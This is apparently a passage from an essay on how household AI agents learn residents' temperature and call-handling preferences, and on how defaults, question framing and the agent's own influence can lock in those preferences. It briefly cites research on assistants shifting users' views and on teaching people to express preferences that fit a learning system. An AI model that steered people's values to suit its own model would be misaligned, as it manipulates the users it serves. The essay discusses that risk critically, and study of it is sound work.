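Fast updating reduces the influence of a bad default but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose Max starts at 20 degrees, his thermostat starts at 21 and nothing else affects either of them. Under the same equations, they converge at about 20.7 degrees when u is 0.05 and 20.3 when u is 0.2. They agree completely in both cases, so an agent that measured only agreement would report no error. Tomašev and colleagues model a related situation they call a trust trap, in which people keep using an assistant that matches their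 values even when both have become poorly suited to the world around them.

The model assumes that assistants influence values but doesn't measure how much. Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. A thermostat that silently holds 21 degrees probably has less effect on what Ruth says she values than an assistant that discusses energy with her every morning.

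Influence can also be deliberate. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how to influence people to express preferences that fit the model a learning system uses. This could make their answers easier to interpret. But if a home agent taught Ruth how to answer its questions, it would be harder to tell whether a later answer reflected her own view or what the agent had taught her.

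### Asking again, discounting acceptance and varying the default

Asking residents about their values every few months would limit lock-in, but the question can influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people were more likely to favour a medical treatment when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. "Are you still happy with 21 degrees?" likewise includes the agent's default in the question. The agent would get better evidence from Max if it asked what temperature he wanted and hid the current setting until he answered.

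Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining at intervals may not help if the person has already changed. In their example, Bob has become a conspiracy theorist and would ask for more conspiracy theories. The agent should therefore keep Ruth's earlier answers with their dates and show her the difference, so that she can say whether she has changed her mind or just got used to the heat. It could also ask her once she has been away for two weeks, when the habit may have weakened.

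Discounting acceptance requires no questions. In the example of Max's thermostat, suppose an evening when he leaves the default alone counts for 0.05 of a choice, while an override counts for 1. After 30 accepted evenings and one override, the average is:

(1.5 × 21 + 1 × 20) / 2.5 = 20.6

A single override now moves the setting by 0.4 degrees instead of 0.03. This corrects a bad default quickly but gives one unusual evening more influence, as a high learning rate would. The agent also can't choose the right discount without knowing how often people leave a setting alone because they like it.

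Varying the default would help the agent find out what a resident wants. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, study how to recover preferences when defaults or other features of presentation influence people's choices. Under certain assumptions, they can identify the preferences of people who choose the same option however it is presented. A home agent could apply this idea to one person over several weeks. If Max changes the temperature to 20 degrees whether the evening default is 19 or 21, he probably wants 20. If he leaves it at 19 one week and at 21 the next, the agent has learned only that he tolerates both.

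Goldin and Reck caution that people whose choices change with the default may have different preferences from people who choose consistently. Max's preferences could differ between evenings in the same way. If he corrects the thermostat only when he is tired and cold, his consistent choices would be too warm for a normal night.

The size of the change matters too. In the OECD offices, lowering the default by one degree reduced chosen settings more than lowering it by two, perhaps because people noticed the larger change and corrected it. If so, an agent meant to learn what residents prefer should make changes large enough to notice, even though some evenings will be less comfortable. Residents should know about the tests and how to change the setting, or the agent will repeat the mistake of counting people who thought they had no choice.

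No room temperature is neutral, since turning the heating off is also a setting. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with their baseline, an agent that takes no action. Phone calls have a more natural baseline, because without an agent the phone would ring. An agent that usually sends the boss's calls to voicemail could let one in ten ring, chosen at random. Otherwise it would never observe whether Max still wants to ignore them. This method wouldn't suit every device, since leaving a front door unlocked at random would be unsafe.

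Ruth might also want the agent to influence her. *Nudgeable, to a degree* reports that more efficient heating settings could cut the energy use of room heating units by about 28 per cent in winter, and that restoring a temperature default every week could save about another 9 per cent. If Ruth wants to save energy but finds 20 degrees cold, she could ask the agent to lower the temperature by half a degree a month until she gets used to it. She would have chosen the direction of the change and could stop it at any point. The agent would still need to ask her in spring whether she is comfortable, because its own settings would again have led to her silence.
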